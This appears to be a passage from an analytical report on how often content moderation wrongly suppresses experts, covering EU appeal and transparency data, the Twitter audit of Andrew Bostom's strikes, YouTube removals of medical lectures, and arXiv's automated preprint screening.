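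The centre made nearly 1,800 decisions on removed posts. It was able to examine the content in almost 600 of those cases, and it overturned 52% of those removals. The European Commission also reports 52%, but its figure covers all the independent bodies in the first half of 2025 and includes disputes about decisions other than removals.

Of the nearly 1,800 cases, the share of wrongful removals would be 17% if every default case had been a correct removal and 84% if every one had been a mistake. This range applies only to people who were persistent enough to bring a case, so it can't be extended to removals in general.

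The results for posts that the centre examined varied by rule:

| Rule behind the removal | Overturned | Upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted goods and services | 65 | 35 |
| Fraud and scams | 19 | 14 |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 111 | 118 |
| Hate speech | 35 | 42 |
| Harassment and bullying | 17 | 23 |
| Misinformation | 0 | 12 |

The 65% rate for restricted goods is the highest in the centre's figures for removals. Rules on restricted goods typically cover drugs, so they can catch people who write about medicines as well as people who sell them. The centre mentions "crucial health information" among the material that users unfairly lost, but it doesn't count such cases separately.

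All 12 misinformation removals stood, but 12 cases are too few to show that the platforms' misinformation filters are accurate. Even if they were a random sample of such disputes, the overturn rate could be as high as 22% at the 95% confidence level. The sample may also be skewed, because it includes only cases in which a platform handed over the post, and platforms may be more willing to do that when their decision is easy to defend. The centre doesn't describe the 12 posts, so it's unclear how many were about science rather than subjects such as wars or elections.

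The centre's standard of review matters more than the sample size. The centre assesses whether a decision was consistent with the platform's own policies, including any exceptions the platform makes with reference to human rights, not whether the post was true. All 12 posts whose removal it upheld could therefore have been accurate.

Most people who brought misinformation disputes wanted posts removed rather than restored. The centre examined 310 posts that platforms had left up after someone reported them as misinformation, about 26 times the number of misinformation removals it examined. It disagreed with the platform in only 31% of these cases, compared with 70% for posts reported as hate speech. Platforms may judge misinformation well, or their rules against it may now be so narrow that few posts break them.

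The centre's figures also omit many of the ways an expert can lose an audience. It began accepting disputes about demotions and warning screens only in March 2026. It received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts but could examine the content in fewer than 150. None of the reviewed removals in its breakdown by platform came from YouTube. YouTube said in 2025 that the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed for sharing users' data, according to *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*. YouTube has since signed an agreement with the centre and begun sending it content.

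A favourable ruling doesn't guarantee that the post is restored, because the centre's decisions are not binding. The centre also lacks consistent data on whether platforms follow them. Its decisions take 65 days on average. A photographer's picture can still be useful after that long, but a researcher's warning about a new side effect may come too late for the doctors who needed it.

### What the EU's database leaves out

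The EU also has a public database that covers moderation decisions whether or not anyone appeals them. When a platform restricts a post or an account, the DSA generally requires it to send the database a "statement of reasons", a short record of what it did and why. Trujillo and colleagues collected all 630 million statements from eight large social networks for July to December 2025.

The statements contain only metadata, such as the type of content, the ground for the decision and whether software was involved. They don't include the post or anything that would let a reader find it. Someone checking whether a platform had removed accurate posts about vaccines could learn that a video came down on a certain date, but not what anyone said in it. Each statement describes the original decision, so it doesn't show whether an appeal succeeded.

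Many decisions are missing altogether. Since the second half of 2025, platforms have had to use the same categories in the database and in their own reports. According to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), this would allow the two to be compared at scale. Trujillo and colleagues compared them for actions platforms took on their own initiative under their own rules, which should match in both sources.

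| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
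| X | none | 20.9 million |

For YouTube, the database holds fewer than 1% of the actions on users' content that the company reported. Mislabelling can explain little of the gap, because 49 million of YouTube's 51.9 million statements were about advertisements, which leaves fewer than three million to cover 30 million actions. The law doesn't require statements for deceptive commercial content posted in bulk, which may explain part of the gap. A sample from the database would still miss nearly all of YouTube's actions on users' videos.

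X sends statements only about illegal content. It labelled almost all of them as concerning synthetic media and as decided without automation on the day the content appeared. Trujillo and colleagues consider this implausible. Facebook and Instagram marked no statements as fully automated, although their own reports describe extensive automated moderation. So even someone who had the posts couldn't use the database to tell whether software or people make more mistakes on these platforms.

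Trujillo and colleagues recommend compulsory fields, clearer definitions and automatic checks before publication. These changes would make the counts more reliable, but outsiders would still need to see the posts to judge whether the platforms were right to remove them.

### Why scientific posts don't appear in the figures

Platforms sort their decisions by the rule a post supposedly broke, and no rule is about science. The nearest category is misinformation, which is small and also includes posts on other subjects. At TikTok, it accounts for around 1% of the videos removed in the European Economic Area, so the overall reinstatement figures would barely change even if TikTok reversed every misinformation removal.

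YouTube has reported misinformation separately since 2022, but the category combines medical claims with manipulated media and election interference. For a time it also included some channels that YouTube had closed for deceptive practices, but the company moved these to its spam category in 2025. The misinformation figures can therefore change because of an election or a change in how YouTube categorizes channels.

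Even a category limited to medical misinformation would miss many of the relevant mistakes. TikTok filed Full Fact's video under violence and crime, and a filter could similarly file a toxicologist's lecture under drugs or an anatomy lesson under nudity. To find such posts in the appeals data, someone would have to read the posts and decide which came from people trained in the subject.

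## Audits and documented cases of suppressed experts

In 2022, Twitter staff re-examined five tweets by Andrew Bostom, a Rhode Island physician and retired Brown University academic whose account the company had suspended, and found that only one had broken the rules. Most other evidence about suppressed experts comes from the experts themselves, groups that campaign for them, or reporters who followed up a complaint.

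### Andrew Bostom's five strikes

In March 2021, Twitter introduced a system under which a first violation of its COVID-19 policy had no consequences, a second locked the account for 12 hours, and a fifth led to a permanent ban, according to Fortune (2021). Under such a system, people who post more are more likely to be banned by mistake. If a filter wrongly acted on 1% of acceptable tweets about COVID-19, and its mistakes were independent, someone who wrote 50 such tweets would have about a 1 in 7,000 chance of a permanent ban, while someone who wrote 500 would have a 56% chance.

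One of Bostom's strikes was for a tweet of 19 June 2022 about a study of Israeli semen donors. He wrote that Pfizer's vaccine "temporarily impairs semen concentration", with an apparent recovery after about five months, and asked whether a booster would cause another decline. MRC Free Speech America's *Andrew Bostom* gives the full text, taken from screenshots he published. According to *#Twitterfiles Vindicate Dr. Andrew Bostom*, on the conservative blog Legal Insurrection, the researchers found that sperm concentration was 15.4% lower 75 to 120 days after vaccination than before it, and that it was still lower after 150 days, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. Bostom's summary was accurate and, if anything, favoured the vaccine, because the lack of a significant difference does not prove that the donors had recovered.

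Twitter suspended Bostom within three days. After a letter from his lawyer on 14 July, it reinstated the account and admitted that the suspension was an error. It suspended him again on 27 July over a tweet from the day before, according to a second letter that appears in *Attorney James Lawrence Threatens Twitter That I Will Be The Lead Plaintiff* (Bostom, 2022).

The audit took place after the lawyer intervened, and Zweig found its result in Twitter's logs. A "valid" violation meant that a tweet broke Twitter's rule, so the audit could reveal errors in enforcement but not in the policy itself. Twitter (2020) had set three conditions for removing a tweet: it had to make a definite claim of fact meant to influence people's behaviour, the claim had to be false or misleading, and believing the claim had to be likely to cause harm. "Misleading" included information presented in a potentially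 confusing way, so a tweet containing only true statements could still be a valid violation.

Twitter upheld only one strike against Bostom, for an April 2022 tweet. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Twitter Suspended A Medical Doctor For Citing COVID Data*, he argued that COVID-19 was less dangerous to children than flu, and that the COVID-19 vaccine was more dangerous to them than the flu vaccine. He cited a CDC study of 182 children who died in 2020 with a COVID-19 diagnosis, which had contributed little to 64 of the deaths, and compared its figures with more than 480 flu deaths in the 2019–20 season. For the vaccines, he compared hospitalisations reported to VAERS.

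Zweig calls Bostom's conclusion "totally legitimate", but the comparison behind it is weak. The flu figure appears to be a CDC estimate that accounts for deaths in which flu was never tested for, while the COVID-19 figure counts only children with a diagnosis. VAERS reports do not establish cause, and providers had to report serious events after COVID-19 vaccination whatever the cause, which makes those vaccines look worse than older ones. A careful reviewer could have called the tweet misleading without finding a false number in it.

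The tweet behind the July suspension raises a similar problem. Bostom wrote that the only randomised trial data from children showed "zero hospitalizations prevented by vaccination". His lawyer supported this with a Pfizer trial in children under two, in which nobody in the placebo group had gone to hospital. But a vaccine cannot prevent hospitalisations in a trial where the unvaccinated children have none. If one in 2,000 unvaccinated children needed hospital treatment during a trial, a placebo group of 600 would have about a 74% chance of having no cases, however well the vaccine worked. Bostom's statement could therefore be true but give parents almost no information about the vaccine.

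He also wrote that, in adults, vaccination had caused more serious adverse events than it had prevented hospitalisations. The reanalysis he relied on made that comparison only for a narrower set of events, those "of special interest", and he did not mention this limit. None of the published accounts dates the audit or lists all five audited tweets, so it is unclear whether this tweet was among them.

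After the audit, Twitter's Site Integrity team planned to lift the suspension and told colleagues to get its approval before acting on the account again, the Daily Caller News Foundation reports. But the account stayed suspended until Christmas Day. Bostom told the outlet that he never heard back about his four appeals, although his own blog says that Twitter rejected one. A lawyer's letter was more effective than his appeals. Twitter had good reason to take it seriously, because the lawyer had also represented Alex Berenson, a former New York Times reporter who sued the company over his own ban and won a settlement.

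### How the audit became public

Elon Musk, a longstanding critic of pandemic restrictions, bought Twitter in October 2022. In *Our Reporting at Twitter* (2022), Bari Weiss, the founder of The Free Press, writes that Musk texted her on 2 December to ask whether she wanted to look through the company's archives. In a passage quoted by the conservative blog Power Line (2022), Weiss says the only condition was that the reporters publish their findings on Twitter first. The Free Press then sent Zweig, who had spent three years criticising the evidence behind US pandemic policy and already suspected Twitter of suppressing dissent.

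MM+M reported that Katrine Wallace, an epidemiologist at the University of Illinois Chicago, accused Musk of cherry-picking old files. That is a fair criticism of the sample, but it does not invalidate the audit's findings. Zweig also reported some evidence in Twitter's favour, including that employees often debated cases in great detail and did not give the government everything it asked for.

The audit cannot establish Twitter's error rate. The company removed more than 11,000 accounts under its COVID-19 policy, and it reviewed this one because a lawyer had complained. Even if the five strikes had been a random sample from all accounts, four mistakes out of five would be compatible with a true error rate between 28% and 99%. But one person wrote all five tweets, mostly on similar subjects, so the same features may have triggered the filter each time.

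### A bot and a reviewer who agreed

Zweig found another case in which human review failed to correct the software. @KelleyKga, a self-described public health fact-checker, cited CDC data to show that COVID-19 was not the leading cause of death in children. A bot flagged the tweet and many users reported it. A human reviewer then labelled it "misleading", and Twitter disabled replies and likes. The tweet she was replying to contained a false claim but got no label.

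Her statement was correct. PolitiFact cites a 2023 study that ranked COVID-19 fifth among disease-related causes of death from birth to age 19, and including accidents and violence could not raise its rank. When she asked about the label, Twitter replied that it prioritized content "that could lead to increased exposure or transmission". That reply addresses only potential harm, but the company's published tests also required the tweet to be false or misleading.

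A second check reduces errors only to the extent that it doesn't repeat the first check's mistakes. Suppose a bot wrongly flags 1% of acceptable tweets. If a reviewer judges independently and wrongly confirms one in ten of those flags, 0.1% of acceptable tweets are still wrongly labeled. If the reviewer tends to trust the bot and confirms eight in ten, the share only drops to 0.8%.

Twitter's automated tools and human reviewers both relied on judgments made by its employees. Staff applied the first vaccine labels, and their decisions then trained the automated tools, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Twitter’s new COVID-19 misinformation policy gives users 5 strikes before they’re out*. Some of the human reviewers were contractors in places such as the Philippines, who answered set questions from drop-down menus that led to a predetermined verdict. Zweig says that senior employees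 chose the inputs for both these decision trees and the bots. If those employees believed that playing down the risk to children was misleading, the bots and the contractors would both have been set up to treat an accurate statistic about that risk as misleading.

Zweig gives further examples, including a physician's tweet about a peer-reviewed Israeli study that found an association between mRNA vaccines and cardiac arrests in young people. Twitter labelled it misleading. The label was an error if the tweet only reported the association, but not if it presented the association as proof of cause. Like Kulldorff's tweet, these examples show that Twitter acted against qualified people who cited real data, but Zweig chose them from an archive that outsiders cannot search.

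### Thirteen interviews

For *Censorship and Suppression of Covid-19 Heterodoxy*, Shir-Raz, Elisha and colleagues (2022) interviewed 13 doctors and scientists from seven countries, 12 of them men. Eleven had medical training, in fields such as cardiology and epidemiology, and the other two were researchers in risk management and psychology. The interviews averaged about an hour and a half, and the team sorted the answers into themes.

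One interviewee said that YouTube took down a video of four slides about a journal article. Another, who had long posted teaching material there, said that YouTube now took only seconds to reject any video that mentioned vaccines. No human could have watched a lecture in that time, so if the description is right, software made the decision. A third was on a sixth Twitter account. The quotations about online removals come from four of the 13 interviewees, and the researchers do not say how many of the others had similar experiences.

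The researchers found participants by searching Google for doctors and scientists known for criticising pandemic policy, then used "snowball" sampling, in which people already contacted refer researchers to others. This is a normal way to study people's experiences, which was the stated aim. It cannot show how common those experiences were, because everyone in the sample was selected for having had them. The researchers checked some accounts against documents, but the interviewees supplied those documents.

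*Criticism and quality control ≠ “Censorship and defamation”* (Respectful Insolence, 2022), a post by a surgeon who blogs about medical misinformation, accused researchers studying suppression of interviewing "a bunch of cranks" and treating ordinary criticism as suppression. The study does define suppression very broadly. One interviewee complained that the Wall Street Journal had let a junior doctor publish an article attacking him and his colleagues, which is disagreement rather than censorship. Others described lost jobs, lawsuits and rejected preprints, none of which involved a social network's filter. *Covid cover-up* (Martin, 2025), by one of the same researchers, distinguishes four methods used against contrary views during the pandemic: censoring them, flooding people with the official view, ignoring critics and attacking critics.

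The surgeon also argues that many of the suppressed views were wrong. The Great Barrington Declaration, for instance, relied on people staying immune after an infection, and later variants of the virus evaded that immunity. Shir-Raz and colleagues include among the dissenting positions the belief that hydroxychloroquine and ivermectin are effective treatments for COVID-19. Large randomised trials have since refuted that belief, so the evidence would now support a platform that removed a video recommending either drug for the disease.

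Still, the surgeon was guessing who the anonymous interviewees were and did not assess their removed videos. Someone who is wrong about ivermectin can also post four accurate slides about a journal article, so judging whether YouTube was right to remove the slides requires looking at them.

### A tally of 32 doctors

In February 2022 the Media Research Center, a conservative American group that accuses technology companies of bias, counted more than 800 prominent people and organisations whose posts or accounts platforms had removed, suppressed or flagged over COVID-19. Its vice-president, Dan Gainor, said that 32 of them were doctors, according to Evans (2022) in *Big Tech Censored Dozens of Doctors, More Than 800 Accounts*.

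Doctors made up about 4% of the tally, which also included members of Congress and broadcasters such as Joe Rogan and Tucker Carlson. The tally combined bans with much milder actions. Its entries included Facebook's "missing context" label on a BMJ article about data integrity in Pfizer's vaccine trial, and Twitter's permanent ban of Robert Malone, a scientist who had worked on early mRNA technology and questioned the vaccines' safety.

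The group was looking for prominent people who had objected publicly, so it was unlikely to count a little-known doctor who accepted a removal. It also had no figure for how many doctors had posted about COVID-19, so its count of 32 can't show what share of them was affected. The count is a rough minimum for the number of doctors affected, but not for the number of false positives, because it includes cases whether or not the doctor was right.

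The tally and the interview study may also overlap. One interviewee contacted a "Media Resource Centre" in Washington that fights censorship, almost certainly the group behind the tally, which then published an article about the case. Both sources also cite Facebook's deletion of the Great Barrington Declaration's page in February 2021. Techdirt reports that a colleague of Bhattacharya who had helped organise the declaration attributed the removal to anti-vaccine users, who had reported the page in large numbers, claiming that the declaration was secretly a plot to promote vaccination. If so, the removal was probably a mistake, but counting it as Facebook enforcing official views on lockdowns would be misleading.

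### Educators caught by the same rules

Platforms also removed material by people who broadly agreed with health authorities. Roger Seheult, a lung specialist in California, regularly posted lectures about the coronavirus on the YouTube channel MedCram, which had more than 700,000 subscribers. In the spring of 2020, YouTube deleted five of the lectures. All five were about possible treatments, including two on hydroxychloroquine and one on remdesivir, according to Bloomberg News' *YouTube Virus Misinformation Fight Trips on Drug Touted by Trump* (2020).

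Seheult appealed, and a viewer started a petition. YouTube had restored the lectures by the time Bloomberg News published its story, and told the reporters that it sometimes makes "the wrong call". By the company's own admission, then, these five removals were enforcement errors. YouTube did not explain what had triggered the removals. Bloomberg News suspected software that scanned for talk of cures, which is plausible because YouTube was relying more on automation while its reviewers were at home.

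The lectures covered new studies and preprints, whose findings might not hold up. Bloomberg News illustrated how unsettled the science was with a paper published in The Lancet the week before, which linked hydroxychloroquine to a higher risk of death. The Lancet retracted it a week after the story appeared because its authors could no longer vouch for the data. A moderator who treated that paper as the standard of truth at the end of May would have penalised anyone who doubted it, including people whose doubts were justified.

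In 2021, a scientist who streams as Scientist Mel posted a two-hour video debunking claims by opponents of vaccines and masks, and YouTube gave her channel a strike for medical misinformation. When she appealed, YouTube replied that it had reviewed the content "carefully" and confirmed the violation. After the case drew attention on Twitter, YouTube admitted the mistake, restored the video and removed the strike, according to Techdirt's *Impossibility Of Content Moderation*. Techdirt suggests that a reviewer skimming two hours of footage would see the false claims and miss the rebuttals.

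A third removed video came from the libertarian magazine Reason, which published it in March 2020. It was about an anonymous biologist who was trying to copy an experimental coronavirus vaccine at home. Fifteen months later, YouTube removed it with an automated notice citing its policy on spam, deceptive practices and scams. When the magazine appealed, YouTube rejected the appeal, this time citing medical misinformation, according to Weissmueller (2021) in *Why Did YouTube Remove This Reason Video?*

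At the time, YouTube still counted medical misinformation as spam in its public statistics, which may explain the seemingly odd change of reason. If the notice used the same broad heading, the video was caught by a health filter rather than the spam filter.

This removal is also the least clear-cut of the three. Weissmueller, who made the video, is a journalist, and YouTube did not concede a mistake. He calls the video a factual report and points out that his source acknowledged that most people would not want to inject an unapproved vaccine. YouTube could reply that a sympathetic report about injecting an unapproved vaccine is dangerous even if every statement in it is true.

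### Dissenters or educators

These cases don't show that dissenters suffered most, even though they include dozens of dissenters and only a handful of educators. An advocacy group went looking for dissenters, and nobody seems to have made a comparable effort to find debunkers who lost a video. Reporters also mostly hear about people with a large audience or a good lawyer; Seheult had his subscribers, and Scientist Mel had supporters on Twitter.

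Whether "most" refers to the number of errors or the error rate also matters. If mainstream experts write far more posts than dissenters, they can have more posts wrongly removed in total even though each acceptable post by a dissenter is more likely to be removed.

A rule against contradicting health authorities can produce policy errors only against people who contradict them, so dissenters were bound to suffer almost all such errors, however well the software worked. It is unclear whether dissenters or educators suffered more enforcement errors. Educators are at risk because they repeat false claims to rebut them, and dissenters because their accurate posts resemble the banned claims.

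Platforms may also correct mistakes against debunkers faster than mistakes against dissenters. YouTube restored Scientist Mel's video within days of the publicity, while Bostom waited five months even though Twitter's own staff had sided with him on four of five strikes. One possible reason is that restoring a dissenter may look like an endorsement, whereas a company can restore a debunking video without changing its position. This explanation fits the cases, but they are far too few to test it and come from two different companies.

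### YouTube lets banned channels apply to return

In September 2025, YouTube's parent company Alphabet told the US House Judiciary Committee that creators banned under YouTube's former COVID-19 and election rules would get a chance to return, according to CBS News' *YouTube to start bringing back accounts of creators banned for misinformation*. Creators have to apply, and YouTube said it would begin with a small portion of the banned channels, according to EMARKETER's *YouTube will reinstate accounts banned for Biden-era misinformation violations*.

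A channel's return does not show that its removal was a false positive. YouTube offered a second chance to people who had broken rules that no longer existed, and it did not announce any review of whether their videos had been accurate. The offer also covered people banned for false claims about elections. A count of returning channels could therefore include some that had promoted useless treatments and miss some that had posted accurate lectures but whose owners never applied.

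Alphabet came close to admitting policy errors. In a passage quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, it wrote that its reliance on health authorities had been "well-intentioned" but should never have come at the expense of public debate. It did not name any claim it had been wrong to remove. Alphabet also had a political reason to sound apologetic, because it was answering subpoenas from a committee whose Republican chairman, Jim Jordan, had spent years investigating the Biden administration's dealings with technology companies.

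Alphabet also alleged that the Biden administration had pressed it to remove COVID-19 videos that did not violate its policies, according to Engadget's *YouTube may reinstate channels banned for spreading covid and election misinformation*. If YouTube complied, those removals were enforcement errors that testing its software would not reveal. The allegation does not establish how often YouTube complied or whether any of the videos came from experts.

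### An audit that could measure the rate

A proper audit would have to choose its cases before anyone knew how the platform had treated them. It could work as follows:

1. Researchers draw up a list of experts from medical registers and publication databases, and match the names to accounts. They include people with minority views and do not look at who has complained.
2. The platform supplies every post those experts made on the chosen subject during a set period, including removed posts, along with its logs. The logs need to show the classifier's score, any human review, any demotion and the result of any appeal.
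3. The researchers draw random samples from the posts that the platform acted on and from those it left alone.
4. Specialists rate each post without knowing who wrote it or what happened to it. They judge it by the evidence available on the day it appeared.
5. Other reviewers, also working blind, decide whether the post broke the platform's written rule at the time.

Keeping the last two steps apart would distinguish policy errors from enforcement errors. The specialists should also have to say whether a competent colleague could defend the post, even if they disagree with it. Otherwise, a panel drawn from the majority would tend to mark minority views as wrong. When the specialists are split, the researchers should report the post as contested instead of taking a vote. Blinding will sometimes fail because a specialist may recognise a famous tweet.

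Sampling the posts a platform acted on separately from those it left alone saves a lot of work. Suppose the experts wrote 100,000 posts and the platform acted on 1,000. A simple random sample of 2,400 posts would include only about 24 that the platform had acted on. The researchers could instead sample 400 of the 1,000 and 2,000 of the other 99,000. If the raters found 240 of the 400 acceptable, about 600 of the platform's 1,000 actions were wrong. If they found 1,980 of the 2,000 acceptable, about 98,010 of the posts left alone were acceptable. The false positive rate would be 600 ÷ (600 + 98,010), or about 0.6%, and precision would be 40%.

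The same audit could compare dissenters with mainstream experts if the samples were large enough. If a platform wrongly acted on 8% of dissenters' acceptable posts and 1% of mainstream experts', a random sample of about 140 acceptable posts from each group would be enough to detect the difference four times out of five. If the rates were 2% and 1%, the audit would need about 2,300 posts from each group.

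The platform's records are the hardest part of an audit to obtain. The EU's Digital Services Act may help, because it allows approved researchers to request internal data from the largest platforms to study certain risks to society. It may be too late to audit posts from the pandemic years, such as 2021, because an audit needs the text of the removed posts and the platforms may no longer have it.

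## Screening at preprint servers

Preprint servers screen submissions before publishing them, so researchers can lose readers before their work reaches any social network. The physicist Paul Ginsparg started the largest server, arXiv, in 1991, and it now covers physics, mathematics, computer science and several other subjects. According to Scientific American, physicists like to say that a paper that isn't on arXiv doesn't exist, so a wrongful rejection there can harm an author more than a deleted tweet.

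arXiv doesn't try to determine whether a paper is correct. Reyes-Galindo (2016), in *Automating the Horae*, a sociological study of the server's filters, explains that moderators should reject a paper if a competent journal editor in the field would not even send it to referees. By that standard, rejecting a paper is an enforcement error if it deserved a referee's attention, even if the referee would then have found a serious mistake.

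### From upload to announcement

At the time of the study, software first checked every submission for technical problems such as a duplicated file. Two other programs then compared the text's vocabulary with that of earlier papers in each subject category and examined its style, respectively. Authors also needed either a recognised academic affiliation or an endorsement from someone who already published in the field.

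Volunteer moderators, who are experts in the subject, decide what happens next. If a paper looks acceptable, the moderator does nothing and arXiv posts it, according to the server's guide *Volunteer Moderators*. Otherwise, the moderator can put the paper on hold, move it to another category or reject it. The software flags papers with unusual wording for closer scrutiny but doesn't reject them, the science magazine Nautilus reported in 2016. Moderators had less than a day to check each paper, and sometimes only four hours, so a flag could easily influence them.

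Nautilus reported that arXiv's software might also flag authors with earlier rejections, and arXiv still tells such authors to expect closer scrutiny. One wrongful rejection can therefore make another more likely, as strikes do on social networks.

### Why an unusual paper fits no category

Ginsparg wrote the vocabulary program to sort papers by subject, a task that had been taking up moderators' time. The program worked out which words best predicted a paper's category by counting the words in papers that moderators had already sorted, rather than using a list of keywords from Ginsparg.

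Programs of this type, called naive Bayes classifiers, give each category a score:

Score = P(category) × P(word 1 | category) × P(word 2 | category) × …

P(category) is the share of past papers in that category, and P(word | category) is the share of all the words in those papers that were this particular word. Suppose that two categories are equally common and that three words appeared in their past papers at these invented rates:

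| Word | Gravity, per 10,000 words | Quantum information, per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| horizon | 40 | 1 |
| entropy | 20 | 20 |
| qubit | 1 | 50 |

A conventional paper on black holes uses "horizon" and "entropy" ten times each. Its score for gravity is about 10 quadrillion (40 to the power of 10) times its score for quantum information, so the program classifies it as gravity with near certainty.

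A second paper applies quantum information theory to black holes, using "horizon" ten times and "qubit" ten times. Quantum information is only about nine times more likely than gravity, which is close to a tie on this scale. The paper also fits its best category poorly. On average, each of its 20 words is four times less likely there than the first paper's words are in gravity, which makes the 20 words together about a trillion times less likely.

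A program that flags papers that don't fit any category well will flag the second paper. The program's scores don't depend on whether the physics is right, so the first paper would get the same score and pass even if it contained a fatal algebraic error.

Ginsparg noticed that the papers his program couldn't classify were often fringe theories, though he hadn't set out to judge quality. He called this "The Holy Grail of Crackpot Filtering". It works because scientists learn over years of training to write like their colleagues, and most amateurs never do. But physicists who borrow methods from a neighbouring field also write differently from their colleagues, as does anyone working on a subject so new that few earlier papers mention it.

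The style program ignores technical terms and measures how often very common words such as "and" and "that" appear. It reduces these frequencies to the few dimensions along which papers differ most, then looks for papers that lie far from the rest. Ginsparg told Reyes-Galindo that the frequencies vary mainly with the subject and the author's native language. Russian has no articles, for example, so a Russian physicist may write "the" less often than an American one. The physicist's paper wouldn't be an outlier if the program had processed plenty of papers by Russian speakers. Authors whose first language is rare on arXiv are probably at greater risk of being flagged, although arXiv does not seem to publish flag rates by language.

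Mistakes can also reinforce themselves, because moderators see the classifier's results and arXiv updates its filters based partly on their decisions. Suppose the classifier flags ten sound papers that combine two fields, and a hurried moderator trusts the flags and rejects eight. If the next version is trained on those rejections, it will be more likely to flag similar papers. The moderators whom Reyes-Galindo interviewed resisted the idea that the filters strongly shaped their decisions, but the study did not test this.

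### Papers that arXiv moved or turned away

Moderators can also move a paper to "general physics", an ordinary-sounding category that many physicists regard as a dumping ground. In a history of how libraries sorted physics preprints, Roth (2026) argues that when arXiv's software recommends moving a paper, it separates insiders from outsiders based on habit rather than an ideal classification of physics. The problem predates the software. In 1965, the staff manual of the library at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, described rejecting borderline material as "inevitably somewhat arbitrary".

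Reyes-Galindo interviewed five moderators in 2015 and a few people who had dealt with arXiv from outside the mainstream, including two junior scientists who had trouble posting. The study concentrated on people near the boundary of the mainstream and left out those who oppose mainstream physics altogether.

One example is a physicist with the pseudonym Sisyphus, who had held temporary posts at about a dozen highly ranked universities. He had posted papers in arXiv's high-energy theory category without difficulty until he submitted one based on unusual mathematics he had used since the 1970s. By his account, arXiv rejected it because he had been writing such papers for decades and the referee saw no reason to keep posting them. After he published a paper in conference proceedings, arXiv agreed to list it, but only under general physics.

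If this account is right, a person rejected the first paper, so the case is better evidence about moderators than about software. It also doesn't show that his physics was correct. A scientist who knew the same mathematics read a similar paper that arXiv had moved to general physics, and concluded that its author was not a crank. He thought its diagrams would make physicists suspicious, and he left open whether its ideas were right.

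Papers that later pass peer review are better evidence of error, because they were evidently worth refereeing. arXiv's system flagged a paper on black holes by two students of Nicolas Gisin, a quantum physicist at the University of Geneva, and a moderator then rejected it. A modified version later appeared in Physics Letters A, a peer-reviewed journal. The students were working outside their usual field, where the vocabulary program is weakest, though something else may have triggered the flag. Ginsparg, who took no part in the decision, later looked at the students' work and thought it contained elementary errors. Even if he was right, the rejection looks like an enforcement error under the standard Reyes-Galindo describes, unless the paper was worth refereeing only after the changes.

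In August 2021, arXiv rejected a paper by Chao-Yang Lu and Jian-Wei Pan, two highly regarded quantum physicists. Roberto Casadio, a theoretical physicist at the University of Bologna who examined the paper independently, could not understand why. Lu and Pan didn't appeal, and posted it on other servers, including viXra, which accepts almost anything.

### Rejections, holds and appeals

Between July 2014 and June 2015, arXiv rejected just under 1% of physics submissions, and 302 papers ended up in general physics. Around January 2022, Scientific American reported that arXiv put about 6% of all submissions on hold and rejected about 2%. The earlier rejection rate covers only physics, so the increase may not mean that moderation became stricter.

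Even if every rejection was wrong, arXiv wrongly rejected only about one submission in 50. But as on social networks, the rate can be much higher than average for one group, in this case researchers who submit sound but unconventional work.

arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. If the older percentages still applied, moderators would have held about 2,400 of those papers and rejected about 800. The real figures are probably higher, because arXiv has since tightened its rules.

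Moderators also have less time for each paper. arXiv had 205 moderators in 2023, and the busiest month that year brought 20,710 submissions, or about 100 per moderator. The same number of moderators would have had about 200 each in September 2026. According to arXiv's *Annual Report 2023*, high ratios of papers to moderators lead to more and longer holds. The support page *Why is my submission on Hold?* says most holds end within 48 hours, but Gisin's students waited several months for their first rejection.

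When arXiv rejects a paper, only its authors can appeal. According to *Appealing a moderation decision*, they must explain why the moderators should reconsider, and they usually wait about two weeks for a decision, which is final and comes without detailed feedback. arXiv sometimes requires a journal to accept the paper before it will consider the appeal. Journal acceptance can help correct a mistake, but only after the delay that preprints are meant to avoid.

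The lack of feedback also makes it hard to fix a paper. In 2017, arXiv rejected an article by Deepak Vaid, a physicist at the National Institute of Technology Karnataka in India, because of the "highly dramatic" tone of its introduction. When he asked for details so that he could rewrite it, arXiv replied that moderators are not referees and do not provide such details.

arXiv doesn't seem to publish how many appeals it receives or how many succeed. An overturn rate would be of limited use anyway, since neither Gisin's students nor Lu and Pan appealed.

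### COVID-19 papers from one laboratory

medRxiv, which publishes health research, and SSRN, which began with the social sciences, have also drawn complaints about their handling of COVID-19 research. *A comprehensive analysis of articles submitted to preprint servers from one laboratory* (Haslam and Prasad, 2023) traced 16 papers that Vinay Prasad's health policy laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, had submitted to these two servers or to Zenodo, a general repository.

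The servers rejected or removed six of the 16 papers (38%). The laboratory had first submitted four of the six to SSRN and two to medRxiv. All six were about COVID-19, and another server later accepted three of them. The researchers concluded that the servers applied inconsistent standards, screened COVID-19 papers more strictly and were stifling the exchange of scientific information.

Sixteen papers are too few to estimate a rejection rate reliably. Even if they were a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 65%. They also all came from one laboratory, whose head was a prominent critic of pandemic policy, and the researchers were assessing how servers had treated their own work. The six rejected papers were all about COVID-19, but this suggests that servers screened the subject more strictly only if some of the ten accepted papers were about something else. The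 evidence would be strongest if none of the ten concerned COVID-19, because the servers would then have rejected every paper on the subject.

Servers have reason to be stricter about medical papers, because people may act on a claim about a drug or vaccine before anyone has reviewed it. medRxiv says it screens submissions for material that might pose a health risk. Such a policy could explain the rejections, but it doesn't show that the servers applied it well. Acceptance by a second server also doesn't prove that the first was wrong to reject a paper, since servers differ so much in what they accept.

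The six rejections may also have been human decisions. The median time to rejection was four days, compared with two for acceptance, which suggests that somebody read the papers, although a long queue could cause the same delay. If people made the decisions, the rejections can't be used to estimate the error rate of automated filters.

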